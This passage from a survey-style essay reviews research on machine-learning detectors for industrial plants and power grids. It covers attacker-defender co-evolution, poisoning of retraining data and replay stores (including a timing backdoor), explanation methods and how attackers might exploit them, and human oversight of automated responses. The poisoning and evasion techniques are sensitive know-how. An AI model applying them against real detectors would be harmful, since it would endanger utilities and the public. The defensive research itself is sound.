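The game helped TD3 and hurt PPO, and the same happened on both networks when the researchers changed the layout of the lines, with or without a drifting attacker. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the combined method consistently outperforms reinforcement learning alone. The scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.24. In this table, only the improvement in TD3 on the 123-bus network is clearly larger than chance would explain.

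Even that improvement is hard to interpret. TD3 made larger secret changes when the game guided it, so some of the gain may come from the size of the changes. Yet the signal-to-noise ratio rose by only 0.14 decibels, or about 3%, which seems small for a gain of 0.18 in macro-F1.

The "adaptive" attacker here changed its profile over time in a way that the researchers set, regardless of what worked, so it did not learn anything. An attacker who learned would probably try to reproduce the secret voltage pattern in the false data, a case that Algikar and colleagues leave to future work.

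### A chemical plant and a robot arm

*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) used many more rounds of attack and defence, on a simulated chemical plant and a real robot arm that stacks blocks. The attacker proposes changes to sensors, actuators and controller settings, and uses a neural network to predict the results. It gives higher scores to changes that push the plant towards its safety limits. It also favours changes whose effects differ from those of earlier attacks, which stops it from repeating the easiest one.

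The researchers then run the chosen attack on the plant. If the detector misses it or raises a false alarm, they add the recording to the training data and update the detector. They repeat this until the detector performs well enough several times in a row.

The finished co-evolved detector was tested on new attacks that had disrupted the process. On the chemical plant, it caught 89 of 103 attacks and raised false alarms in 7 runs. Three detectors that forecast the process caught all 103, but raised false alarms in 36 to 38 runs. It is unclear which is better, because their false-alarm rates were so different. The robot arm results are clearer. The co-evolved detector caught 38 of 44 attacks, the best of the others caught 14, and none of them raised any false alarms.

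The same attack generator produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, and it made the test attacks without a detector in place. The test therefore shows that the detector can handle new examples of a familiar kind of attack, but not how it would perform if the attacker could then adapt to the finished detector. The shuffling defence was tested against an attacker who could adapt in this way.

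In *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning attacker against a group of detectors on the same simulated chemical plant and on data from a water-treatment plant. They tested their system with parts removed one at a time, and attribute a significant part of its improvement on novel attacks to the co-evolution of attacker and detectors.

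### Cycles, forgetting and unfamiliar opponents

The shuffling defence had only one round of training against a learning attacker, which is too few to tell whether it was improving or cycling through the same strategies. More rounds seem feasible, since the original training on the 118-bus grid took about six hours. The designers could train a new attacker from scratch after each round and check whether it does less damage than the previous one. If the damage rises and falls without a trend, the training is cycling.

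Computing time is a larger obstacle when researchers use a realistic copy of the control network. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) tests defenders that respond to an intrusion by resetting computers or physical processes. Evaluating one defender against one attacker for only 20 episodes of up to 100 steps took about 17 hours on a laptop processor.

A detector can forget earlier attacks even when the attacker never repeats one. A neural network trained only on new examples tends to overwrite what it learned from old ones, so the detector may stop recognising attacks from earlier rounds. Hu and colleagues counter this with replay, keeping a small set of representative past examples and mixing them into each update.

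Replay alone was not enough on the chemical plant. Accuracy rose at first and later fell, because some of the network's neurons had become inactive and it could no longer learn from new data. The researchers periodically reset the least active neurons. They also penalised the network for doing much better on normal data than on attacks, or the reverse. With all three measures, the detector reached the target after 68 recordings instead of 224.

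Replay can also help with cycling if the designers keep whole opponents and not just examples. Each new defender then trains against a population of past attackers, and each new attacker against past defenders. In the game with two detectors, suppose each side replies to the other's whole record instead of its latest move. The utility runs D1 whenever A makes up more than 53% of past attacks, and D2 otherwise. The attacker uses B whenever the utility has run D1 more than 42% of the time, and A otherwise. Both sides still switch back and forth, but over many rounds the utility's share of D1 approaches 42% and the attacker's share of A approaches 53%, the values that guarantee 69%. To benefit, the utility has to keep both detectors and continue choosing between them at random. If it ran only the latest one, it would again be sure of only 40% or 50%.

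That result is exact for small games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With neural networks, each reply is only approximate, and the population contains only attackers that the simulator can represent. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, for example, trains and tests its defenders against the same three attackers. One heads straight for the physical process, one explores the network first, and one avoids components that the defender has recently reset. The third reacts to the defence, but by a fixed rule that the defender has already faced in training. A real intruder might steal a password, bribe a contractor or wait, and more training will not prepare a defender for moves that the simulator leaves out.

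### Retraining on data that an attacker can change

A defender could keep learning from real data while in service, which would expose it to whatever the simulator left out. It also needs updates because grids change as utilities add equipment and customers change their habits. But the attacker may be able to influence the data the defender learns from.

Suppose the expected level of a tank is 50 centimetres, and a detector raises an alarm if the reading differs by more than 5. Every night the detector sets a new expected level from the day's readings, leaving out any that caused an alarm. An attacker who adds 4 centimetres to the reported level sets off no alarm, and the next day the expected level is 54. If the attacker adds another 4 centimetres each day, the expected level reaches 90 after ten days. If the detector also trained on older data, the expected level would still rise, but more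 slowly.

Early evidence on whether this works in practice was mixed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tried to poison an autoencoder that kept retraining on data from a water-treatment plant, and the autoencoder resisted all ten relevant attacks. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) succeeded with two methods of generating poisoned data, on both synthetic and real industrial data. As with evasion, the failure of some attacks did not mean that all would fail.

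Periodic retraining on stored data carries a similar risk. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained eleven detectors on supposedly normal data from the same kind of water-treatment plant, and mixed in recordings made during attacks. Such recordings could enter the training data through sabotage, or because someone mislabelled the times of an incident. The best detector on clean data, an autoencoder that looks at sequences of readings, had an F1 score of 0.88. Adding attack recordings equal to 1% of the training data reduced its score to 0.44. The scores of three detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40.

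Simpler models held up much better. A detector based on principal component analysis, which learns the few patterns in which readings normally vary together, scored 0.81 on clean data and lost at most 0.05, even with 10% contamination. A utility that cannot be sure its records are clean might reasonably prefer it. However, these attack recordings were not designed to do as much damage as possible, and Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted this type of detector.

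Another target is the store of past examples that a detector replays to avoid forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on ordinary computer-network traffic, with a detector that learned eight classes of traffic in four stages. When the detector trained only on new data, its final accuracy was 0.5% if normal traffic appeared only in the first stage and 77% if it appeared in every stage. Even in the second case, macro-F1 was only 0.35 because the detector had forgotten many of the attacks. Keeping 10% of past examples for replay raised accuracy to 99.9% in both cases.

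In the next tests, the attacker could change the stored examples. Giving every stored example a wrong label reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 0.5%, even when the store held only 1% of past data. Operators would notice this drop at once. A backdoor was more dangerous because it was harder to notice. The attacker altered some stored examples so that the detector learned to treat a particular timing between messages as a sign of normal traffic. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but in the six of nine tests that gave a valid estimate, at least 95% of attacks with that timing passed as normal.

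*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) treats this contest as a repeated game in which the attacker corrupts some updates and the system tries to limit the resulting error. It distinguishes attackers who can corrupt only a fixed number of updates from those who corrupt a steady share for as long as the system runs. Neither side can work out its best strategy, because neither knows the true distribution of the data.

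As a practical precaution, the utility can train each new version separately, test it on protected normal data and a library of past attacks, and put it into service only if it passes. It can also keep the previous version in case it has to go back. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the replay store against tampering, looking for unusual entries in it, and periodically rechecking its labels and values.

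A gate would stop the detector with the wrong labels, but probably not the one with the backdoor, unless the test attacks happened to use the same timing. In the water-tank example, a gate that compared each new version with the previous day's would find a change of only 4 centimetres and accept the new version. Comparing it with the original version would show the full 40 centimetres. The utility would still need to measure the level another way to find out whether the tank or the data had changed.

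## Do explanations of alarms help operators more than attackers?

An alarm from a learned detector usually shows only that something in the data looks wrong. Operators still have to work out which sensor or actuator to inspect, and a plant or substation may have dozens. Until they know, they cannot tell a forged reading from a broken meter or decide which measurements to stop trusting. Designers can add an attribution method, which scores how much each input, such as a sensor, contributed to an alarm and so gives operators a ranked list of places to look.

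The same list could help an attacker, because it shows which inputs the detector relies on. The white-box attacker in the water-plant tests by Erba and colleagues used this kind of information to decide which reading to adjust next.

### How attribution methods work

The simplest way to explain an alarm is to rank readings by prediction error, so the operator starts with the largest error. A forecasting detector already calculates these errors, but the reading with the largest error may be a symptom of the attack instead of its source.

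Suppose a running pump raises the level of a water tank by 2 centimetres a minute and an open valve lowers it by 1. With the pump running and the valve open, the level rises by 1 centimetre a minute. An attacker then forges the pump's status to read "off", so the detector predicts that the level will fall by 1 centimetre a minute, 2 centimetres less than the actual change. The error appears at the level sensor, although that sensor is working correctly.

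Other methods look for the inputs behind the error. Let p be 1 if the pump reads "running" and 0 if it reads "off", let v be 1 if the valve is open and 0 if it is closed, and let d be the change in level. The squared error is

(d − 2p + v)²

At the time of the alarm, p = 0, v = 1 and d = 1, so the squared error is 4. In a normal minute, with the pump running and the valve closed, p = 1, v = 0 and d = 2, so the squared error is 0.

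SHAP divides the difference between these two scores among the inputs, using a formula from game theory. It switches the inputs from their normal values to their alarm values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

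where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i, and f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their alarm values and the others have their normal ones.

Three inputs can be switched in six orders. Switching the pump changes the score by 4 in the two orders where it is switched first and the two where it is switched last, by 8 when only the valve is switched before it, and by 0 when only the level is. The pump's share is the average over the six orders, which is 4. The same calculation gives the valve a share of 2 and the level a share of −2. The three shares add up to 4, and the forged pump reading has the largest.

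The valve gets 2 points although nothing is wrong with it, because it happened to be closed in the normal minute used for comparison. If the valve had been open in that minute, the pump would get all 4 points. With 50 inputs there are also about 10¹⁵ groups, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the shares from a sample of them.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs them through the detector and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. That model's coefficients are the scores. LEMNA, designed for security applications, fits a mixture of linear models and encourages neighbouring input features to have similar coefficients. SHAP, LIME and LEMNA need only the detector's outputs.

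Gradient methods need access to the detector's internals. They calculate how fast the error changes with a small change in each input. In the tank example, the gradients are −8 for the pump, 4 for the valve and 4 for the level, so the pump has the largest effect. One version, the saliency map, multiplies each gradient by its input. The pump then scores 0, because "off" is recorded as 0. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the designer codes the readings.

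### How often does the ranking find the right device?

Early results were encouraging but came from few attacks. One study correctly traced eight of ten attacks using only a few of the largest errors, and another tested just two attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) ran a much larger test in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, with 156 manipulations of individual sensors and actuators. Of these, 67 came from recorded attacks on two water test plants, WADI and SWaT, and 89 from a simulated chemical plant.

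They used five detectors. Two were statistical methods that model each reading separately: an autoregressive model, which predicts a reading from its own recent values, and PASAD, which measures how far a reading's recent pattern has moved from normal. The other three were neural networks that predict the next set of readings from the previous 50.

The researchers first tried eight attribution methods on artificial data in which a change to one input was the only source of error. The methods were LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps, three refinements of saliency maps, and a counterfactual method that swaps an input for its normal value and measures the change in error. SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps did best, so the researchers used the 156 manipulations to compare these three with ranking by error.

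The table shows the results of ranking inputs by their error when the detector first raised an alarm. The average rank is the manipulated input's place in the list divided by the number of inputs, so lower is better and a random order would give about 0.5.

| Detector | Manipulated input ranked first | Ranked in the top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
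| PASAD | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

With the three neural networks, the manipulated input ranked on average in the top 14% to 19%. In SWaT, which has 51 sensors and actuators, that would be about seventh to tenth place. The statistical detectors did worse, probably because they don't account for the connections between readings and so flag every component that reacts to the attack.

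For each neural network, ranking by error was better at this point than all three more elaborate methods. SHAP had average ranks of 0.19 to 0.22, saliency maps 0.22 to 0.26 and LEMNA 0.24 to 0.25.

### Why the moment of the alarm is a bad time to ask

Many alarms come too early or too late for a good explanation. If the detector reacts within 50 time steps, the window it examines still contains normal data from before the attack. If it reacts much later, the effects have spread to other parts of the plant. In one attack on SWaT, for example, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down part of the plant. The detector's prediction error for that sensor was too small to set off an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had drifted from their expected values.

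Explanations tended to be most accurate for manipulations detected between 50 and 100 time steps, but only 10 of the 103 that the convolutional network detected fell in that range. It caught 52 in the first 50 time steps and 41 after at least 100.

Fung and colleagues then gave each method a window that started exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 with the convolutional network, from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM. Ranking by error changed little, with averages of 0.15 to 0.18. But operators could not use this timing in practice because they do not know when an attack began.

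Combining methods helped even without knowing the start. For a sensor, the researchers added the scores from prediction error, the saliency map and LEMNA, after putting them on a common scale. For an actuator, they used

score = error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

with β greater than 1, because prediction error was a poor guide to manipulated actuators. The combination beat each single method at most points in time. It worked best with β = 2.5 and a wait of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers found these values on the same attacks they used to measure performance, so another plant might need different ones.

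Accuracy also depended on the type of device. With the convolutional network and a window starting at the right time, LEMNA's average rank (lower is better) was 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range of settings, 0.085 for sensors and 0.291 for actuators with a few fixed states, such as on and off. This is a concern for power grids, where a breaker is either open or closed. The methods treat such states as ordinary numbers, which may explain the poor results. Every method was less accurate for smaller manipulations. None of the data came from a grid, so the figures may differ there.

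### What would operators do with an imperfect list?

Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, two of them in electricity. The respondents rated how useful different lists would be, from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"), after an attack on a plant with 34 inputs. The table's percentages are the share of attacks in which the manipulated input would be missing from the list.

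| Inputs shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 inputs, which always includes the right one, scored only 2.43. The respondents wanted a narrower search and would accept some errors in return. The error rates for ranking by error were roughly the high ones in this survey, and those for the combined method were roughly the medium ones. Based on these ratings, the best available explanation would be slightly to moderately useful.

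Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, and they were rating an imagined tool, but their comments suggest how it might help. Respondents complained of false alarms that led to "wild goose chases" and alarms with too little context to trace a cause. Some said they would use a ranked list to choose which tests to run next, or combine it with the control system's logs. Others said operators would not trust a model that was often wrong.

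### Comparing an alarm with similar normal moments

In the tank example, SHAP put some of the blame on the valve because the normal minute it used for comparison was a poor match. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, try to avoid this by choosing the comparison to suit the alarm. To score sensor j, their method looks through past normal data for the K windows in which the other sensors behaved most as they do now. It replaces sensor j's readings with those from each of these windows and measures how far the detector's score falls:

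φⱼ = (1/K) Σ [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j from W′) ]

Here W is the current window, f is the detector's score, and the sum runs over the K similar windows W′. In the tank, the valve is open and the level is rising by 1 centimetre a minute. In normal data, this happens only when the pump is running. Replacing the forged "off" with "running" reduces the squared error from 4 to 0, so the pump scores 4.

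Searching through full windows is slow and sensitive to noise, so the method first compresses each window into a few numbers. One version uses a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that also learns how its codes are distributed. The other uses UMAP, a technique that keeps similar windows close together. Both versions use the three most similar windows.

On SWaT, the autoencoder version ranked an average of 54% of the manipulated inputs in its top three, compared with 39% for a form of SHAP adapted to time series and 5.5% for a standard form of SHAP. For the top ten, the figures were 69%, 60% and 14%. The autoencoder version also did better than both forms of SHAP with each of the five detectors tested. The researchers also injected artificial faults into data from a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, and the method found the affected sensors.

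It is unclear whether this is better than the earlier combined method, because the main comparisons leave out ranking by error, LEMNA and combinations of methods. They also average over all the windows in an attack, whereas Fung and colleagues first looked at the moment of the alarm, when explanations are least reliable.

False grid data of the form a = Hc could be particularly hard for this method, because it assesses each sensor using readings from the others. In the three-bus grid, any two flows determine the third. If an attacker has changed two of them consistently, similar past windows may contain values close to the forged ones. Replacing one forged reading at a time would then barely change the detector's score, and no meter would appear compromised.

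### Explanations as a guide for attackers

Sánchez and colleagues tested whether explanations also help attackers, using a laboratory copy of grid equipment and several public datasets. The experiments appear in a 2026 doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe.

The first target was a detector of attacks on Modbus traffic, with one version based on a random forest and the other on a support vector machine. Both used six features of each message. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and explanations identified the device address and a length field as the most important features. Changing only these two reduced detection of flooding attacks from 94.8% to 1% with the random forest and to 0% with the support vector machine. For attacks that altered data, the support vector machine's detection rate fell from 88.9% to 0%, but the random forest's rose to 100%.

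To check whether the explanations had picked the right features, the researchers changed every possible pair by the same amount. The pair SHAP chose did the most damage. However, six features form only 15 pairs, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could have tried them all without any explanation. Explanations would spare an attacker more trials if the detector had hundreds of inputs. The researchers also changed the features only in a dataset and did not build the corresponding messages, some of which real devices might have rejected.

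In the next experiments, the attacker poisoned training data by adding noise to up to about a quarter of the features. One target was a neural network that sorts power signals into normal ones and various disturbances. The other two were random forests that detect attacks in substation traffic, one in streams of current and voltage measurements and the other in monitoring and control messages. The table gives the average number of disturbances or attacks that each model classed as normal.

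| Model | No poisoning | Random features | Features chosen with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-signal classifier | 26 | 1,063 | 1,056 |
| Detector for current and voltage data | 81 | 97 | 194 |
| Detector for control messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explanations doubled the effect of poisoning on the second model, but its overall accuracy stayed at about 99%, so a utility might not notice the change. In the other two models, explanations made no difference to the number of missed attacks. Even with the second model, explanations did not help the attacker in some variants. When the attacker chose from all the features that either of two explanation methods ranked highly, the model missed between 77 and 83 attacks, about the same as without poisoning.

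Explanations did help attackers against the power-signal classifier in other ways. Poisoning the features chosen by LIME reduced its accuracy from 98% to 39%, while poisoning random features reduced it to 69%. Poisoning a smaller set of 43 features, which both SHAP and another method ranked highly, raised the number of disturbances classed as normal from 26 to an average of 276 and reduced accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. But the standard deviation of that count was 372, and there was no comparison with 43 random features.

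The evidence on model extraction is weaker. The attacker copied an intrusion detector without using explanations, by watching how operators responded to traffic, and then used explanations to find the copy's most influential features. Poisoning one of these features by 1% reduced the original detector's accuracy from 98.9% to 92.4%, and poisoning it by 5% reduced accuracy to 68.4%. Explanations may have made the poisoning more effective, but there was no comparison with an attacker who worked without them.

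In another experiment, explanations made an attack less effective. The attacker tried to smuggle out details of a stolen model by hiding them in images that a detector makes from network traffic. When the attacker chose pixels with a secret pseudorandom pattern, the images could hold 1,000 hidden characters with little effect on the detector. Using explanations to choose the pixels distorted the images and reduced the detector's accuracy after only a few characters.

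The thesis's results support the claim that explanations sometimes help an attacker do more damage with fewer changes, but not its broader conclusion that they consistently make attacks more powerful. The clearest case is the detector for current and voltage data, where attacks altered the same number of features whether they chose them with SHAP or at random.

### Making the detector rely on more than one clue

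Explanations can also help designers find a weakness before an attacker does. They showed that the Modbus detector relied heavily on the device address, which is a poor indicator of whether a message is harmful. Sánchez and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance with a moving target defence that gives each connection a new random address. In a working system, a gateway would translate it back to the real address, so the equipment would not have to change.

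After the change, the random forest relied more on features other than the address. The average size of the SHAP value rose from 0.002 to 0.014 for the length of the message's contents and from 0.005 to 0.009 for the data values. The address's value fell only from 0.021 to 0.019, so the address remained the most important feature.

Accuracy on ordinary attacks fell from 99% to 95% with the random forest and stayed at 100% with the support vector machine. It fell much further with two detectors trained without labelled attacks, from 87% to 47% and from 48% to 26%, because they had relied on the addresses following a fixed pattern.

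The defence did not stop an attacker who designed new disguises to evade it. Accuracy against disguises built by following the gradient was 13% for the random forest and 0% for the support vector machine. The thesis therefore recommends combining the defence with adversarial training and other detectors. The gateway would also add some delay, and if it failed, it could cut off communication with the equipment behind it.

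### Explanations that attackers can manipulate

Attackers can make explanations less accurate by changing how they falsify a reading. In the simulated chemical plant, Fung and colleagues compared three ways of moving a sensor reading to the same false level. The first switched the reading abruptly to a constant value, the second added a constant amount to the genuine readings, which kept their natural noise, and the third moved the reading gradually. The table gives the convolutional network's results, averaged over the five sensors for which all the neural networks detected all three manipulations.

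| Manipulation | Time until alarm | Average rank by error | Average rank by LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 200 s | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Constant amount added | 694 s | 0.140 | 0.423 |
| Gradual drift | 1,232 s | 0.147 | 0.551 |

With a gradual drift, LEMNA was slightly worse than a random order. Ranking by prediction error worked much better, so a utility that uses LEMNA has reason to show operators those errors as well. Five sensors are a small sample, but the other two neural networks gave similar results for LEMNA.

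Explanations are also less accurate when attackers manipulate several inputs at once. With the convolutional network and a window starting at the right time, LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.070 for attacks on one input to 0.252 for attacks on several. An attacker who expects to be caught might exploit this by adding an obvious error to an unimportant sensor, so that operators inspect that sensor first.

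An attacker with a copy of the detector might also search for false readings that lower one sensor's rank in the explanation, just as other attackers search for readings that lower the detector's score. The experiments did not test this or the use of a decoy. Operators might find such tampering hard to recognise, because five of the eight attribution methods use random sampling and can rank the sensors differently each time they run.

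### Who should see an explanation, and when?

As a precaution, a utility could restrict who can see explanations. This would not have stopped the attackers in the Karlsruhe experiments, who calculated explanations from the detector itself or from a copy. Protecting the model and its training data matters more against such attackers. Restricting access would help against an intruder who can read the control room's screens but does not have the model, and who could otherwise learn from each explained alarm which readings revealed the attack. Operators still need to see the explanations, and the utility may have a legal duty to explain its systems to auditors.

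A utility could also show less detail, such as the names of the ten most suspicious devices without exact scores. The survey suggests that operators would lose little, because they mainly want to know where to start, but an intruder would still learn the names. Sánchez and colleagues suggest disclosing explanations selectively or adding random variation to them, but leave both for future work. Random variation could also send operators to the wrong device.

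Another option is a detector whose alarms need less explaining. Fung and colleagues note that detectors based on physical equations raise alarms that are easier to diagnose, and that they suit systems that follow physical laws closely, such as power grids. But such an alarm does not always identify the faulty device. In the three-bus grid, a false reading on one line leaves residuals of the same size on all three lines, so the operator learns only that the three meters disagree. More overlapping meters would narrow the search. False data that agree with one another would not set off an alarm.

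Rules written by engineers are even easier to understand, because the broken rule is the explanation. In some of the attacks in the Karlsruhe tests, one device impersonated another on the local network. The support vector machine detected none of these and the random forest only 5.6%. Sánchez and colleagues propose a simple rule that raises an alarm if two pieces of hardware claim the same network address. The alarm would name both. They do not report testing the rule, and it covers only one kind of attack. Writing rules for a whole plant takes detailed knowledge and a lot of work, although researchers have developed ways to generate some automatically.

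Explanations may be most useful after an attack. Investigators can take old readings from a plant's data historian, the database that stores its measurements, and try several possible starting times for the attack. They can also examine periods when the detector raised no alarm. When Fung and colleagues gave LEMNA windows of data that started at the right time, its average rank for manipulations the neural networks had missed was 0.11 to 0.14, almost as good as for those they had detected. Ranking by error was much worse for missed manipulations, at 0.33 to 0.38.

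Investigators would still have to estimate when the manipulation began. Mishra and colleagues' proposed method might help, because it can also score each moment within a window and so suggest when the abnormal behaviour started. An investigation after an attack comes too late to prevent the damage, but the utility can use it to identify which devices to check or replace before the attacker tries again.

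## What can human oversight add?

Even when an explanation shows an operator where to look after an alarm, the utility must still decide who may act on the alarm and how quickly. It can let software block messages or disconnect equipment automatically, or it can leave the decision to a person. *Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 20 professionals who protect industrial control systems, and 95% of them supported keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. But only 60% considered human analysts more effective than automated systems at detecting anomalies. The respondents were judging the value of their own work, so their opinions are weak evidence that oversight makes a grid safer.

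### Approving, supervising and reviewing

Human-in-the-loop control is the strictest form of oversight. In a looser form, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. In the loosest form, a person reviews the record after the system has acted. The reviewer cannot prevent the first mistake, but can reverse some of its effects and change the settings before the next one.

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, discussed similar levels with 27 security experts, most of them senior managers. The levels ran from AI that only gives advice, through AI that needs approval and AI that a person can veto, to full automation. The experts found it hard to choose a level, and weighed their trust in the tool, the type of task, the benefits and the risks. They were happy for AI to monitor large amounts of data, but wanted people to make final decisions that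 depend on how the organisation works.

Approval and veto differ most when nobody answers, because an action that needs approval does not happen, while one that a person can only veto goes ahead. Some utilities have nobody on duty at night. *Practical Barriers in Implementing Intrusion Detection Systems in Control Systems* (Storm and Hagen, 2023) reports interviews with six security experts from the Norwegian power sector, who described security teams without round-the-clock cover and one arrangement in which staff handled alerts voluntarily, with no shift schedule. At night, such a company would have no automatic defence if it required approval, and full automation if it allowed only a veto.

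### Human time and grid time

A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. In that time, a phasor measurement unit can send up to 15 new readings. Protective relays and breakers typically disconnect a faulty transmission line in about a tenth of a second. Nobody can approve decisions at that speed, and utilities have never asked operators to.

Operators work on a scale of minutes. NERC's standards allow them at most 30 minutes to correct breaches of operating limits that could set off a chain of failures. In the 2003 blackout, the first major line near Cleveland disconnected at 15:05, and the line whose loss started the uncontrolled cascade disconnected at 16:05. Operators would have had an hour to act if they had known what was happening. The cascade then took about seven minutes, and most of the damage came in the last three.

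Human approval is realistic for slow attacks, such as false data that gradually mislead the control room, but it is useless against a forged current reading that makes a relay trip before anyone can respond. Engineers have to build limits into the system beforehand to stop that kind of attack, for example by making the relay check a second measurement.

### Which actions can wait?

Speed is only half of the question, because some mistakes are easy to undo and others are not. Suppose that an alarm is real with probability p. Waiting for approval allows a real attack to do extra damage L, while acting on a false alarm costs C. If the person stops a share r of the mistaken actions, approval is worth the delay when

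r(1 − p)C > pL

Wrongly isolating an office laptop might cost $500 in lost work, while a ten-minute delay might let an intruder spread and do $20,000 of damage. If p = 0.1, even a perfect reviewer would save only $450 on average, while the delay would cost $2,000 on average, so the system should act at once. Wrongly opening a breaker that supplies a town might cost $500,000, and a delay might cost $1 million. At the same p, the reviewer could save up to $450,000 on average, while the delay would cost $100,000 on average, so approval is worthwhile if the reviewer stops more than 22% of the mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything has r = 0 and only adds delay. The formula leaves out the cost of blocking justified actions, which would weaken the case for approval.

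The figures are invented, but the same reasoning suggests how a utility might sort its responses.

| Action | How soon it is needed | If the alarm was false | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | Minutes | One person loses some work, and staff can reconnect it quickly | Automatic, with later review |
| Distrust one sensor | Before the next state estimate | Staff can restore it at once, but the estimate has less data to check against | Automatic if other sensors cover the same equipment |
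| Distrust many sensors | Minutes | Operators may lose sight of part of the grid | Approval |
| Cut a remote connection to a substation | Seconds to minutes | Operators may lose remote control as well | Veto if there is a backup connection, otherwise approval |
| Open a breaker because of a suspected intrusion | Usually minutes | Customers may lose power, and other lines may overload | Approval |

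Even a defence's ability to distrust sensors needs a limit, as the three-bus grid shows. If the defence discards one of the grid's three meters, the other two readings always fit some pair of angles exactly, so the residual is zero whatever their values. An attacker who tricked the defence into discarding a good meter could then falsify either of the others without triggering bad-data detection.

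Any automatic response gives attackers a similar opportunity, because they can try to trigger it. Asiri and colleagues note that intrusion prevention systems designed for office networks can misread industrial protocols and cause unnecessary emergency shutdowns even when no one is attacking.

Approval also fails if nobody knows who may give it. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, reports that uncertainty over who leads the response and who may isolate control systems often causes delays in real incidents and exercises. A utility can settle this in advance at almost no cost by naming the person on each shift who decides and stating what the system should do if that person does not answer.

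### What happens to an alarm today?

*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) examines why industrial plants seldom use AI-based detectors, drawing on interviews with 18 practitioners who protect such plants. The practitioners described work that goes well beyond detection. They raise alarms when something looks abnormal, coordinate the operators' response, and analyse data to improve the alarm rules. An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2024), describes how staff set up the detection system before an incident, diagnose and respond to alarms during it, and adjust the alarm system afterwards.

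The practitioners often struggled with the later tasks, especially diagnosis, but most research on learned detectors tries to improve detection. A detector that finds more attacks but leaves staff to work out the cause adds to the diagnostic work they already find difficult. The ranked lists in the previous section are meant to help with diagnosis, but they are least accurate when the alarm first sounds.

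The interviews also revealed barriers that a better algorithm would not remove. Many plants collect too little data to train a model, and practitioners have little trust in vendors' technology. The researchers recommend interactive pilot projects, in which staff can see how a model behaves before they depend on it. Their poster also lists regulatory requirements as an obstacle.

Electric utilities have much the same trouble with ordinary intrusion detection. The experts whom Storm and Hagen interviewed considered staffing the main barrier. They could buy suitable tools, and most had little trouble getting management's support, but they lacked time to tune the systems and people to respond. In 25 audits of Norwegian energy companies between 2013 and 2022, inspectors recorded three cases where a company had no procedure for responding to security events and two where a company had too few staff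 to handle them. Monitoring did have an unexpected benefit for one interviewee, who said that the ordinary faults it exposed had paid for the whole system.

A utility without enough staff can pay an outside security centre to watch its alerts, but the analysts there may not know the plant. Gnanasekaran, Nilsen and Heegaard interviewed 14 people, mainly in Norwegian industry, for *A Comparative Study of Security Operations Center Models for Operational Technology*. One warned that outside analysts treat alerts from control systems like office computer problems, and another warned that even a normal login can trigger an alert if the analyst lacks context. Four thought AI could help analysts, for instance by sorting alerts or spotting an intruder who makes contact only once every few months, but they wanted people to keep making the decisions.

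Buyers of these tools may not be asking about adaptive attackers. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners from various industries for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. False alarms were by far the practitioners' biggest complaint about machine learning, and few treated resistance to adversarial attacks as a key factor in choosing a tool. They generally wanted to run machine learning detectors alongside human-written rules, and some believed the rules were easier to evade. Vendors therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to reduce false alarms than to pay for the kind of adaptive testing that broke many published defences.

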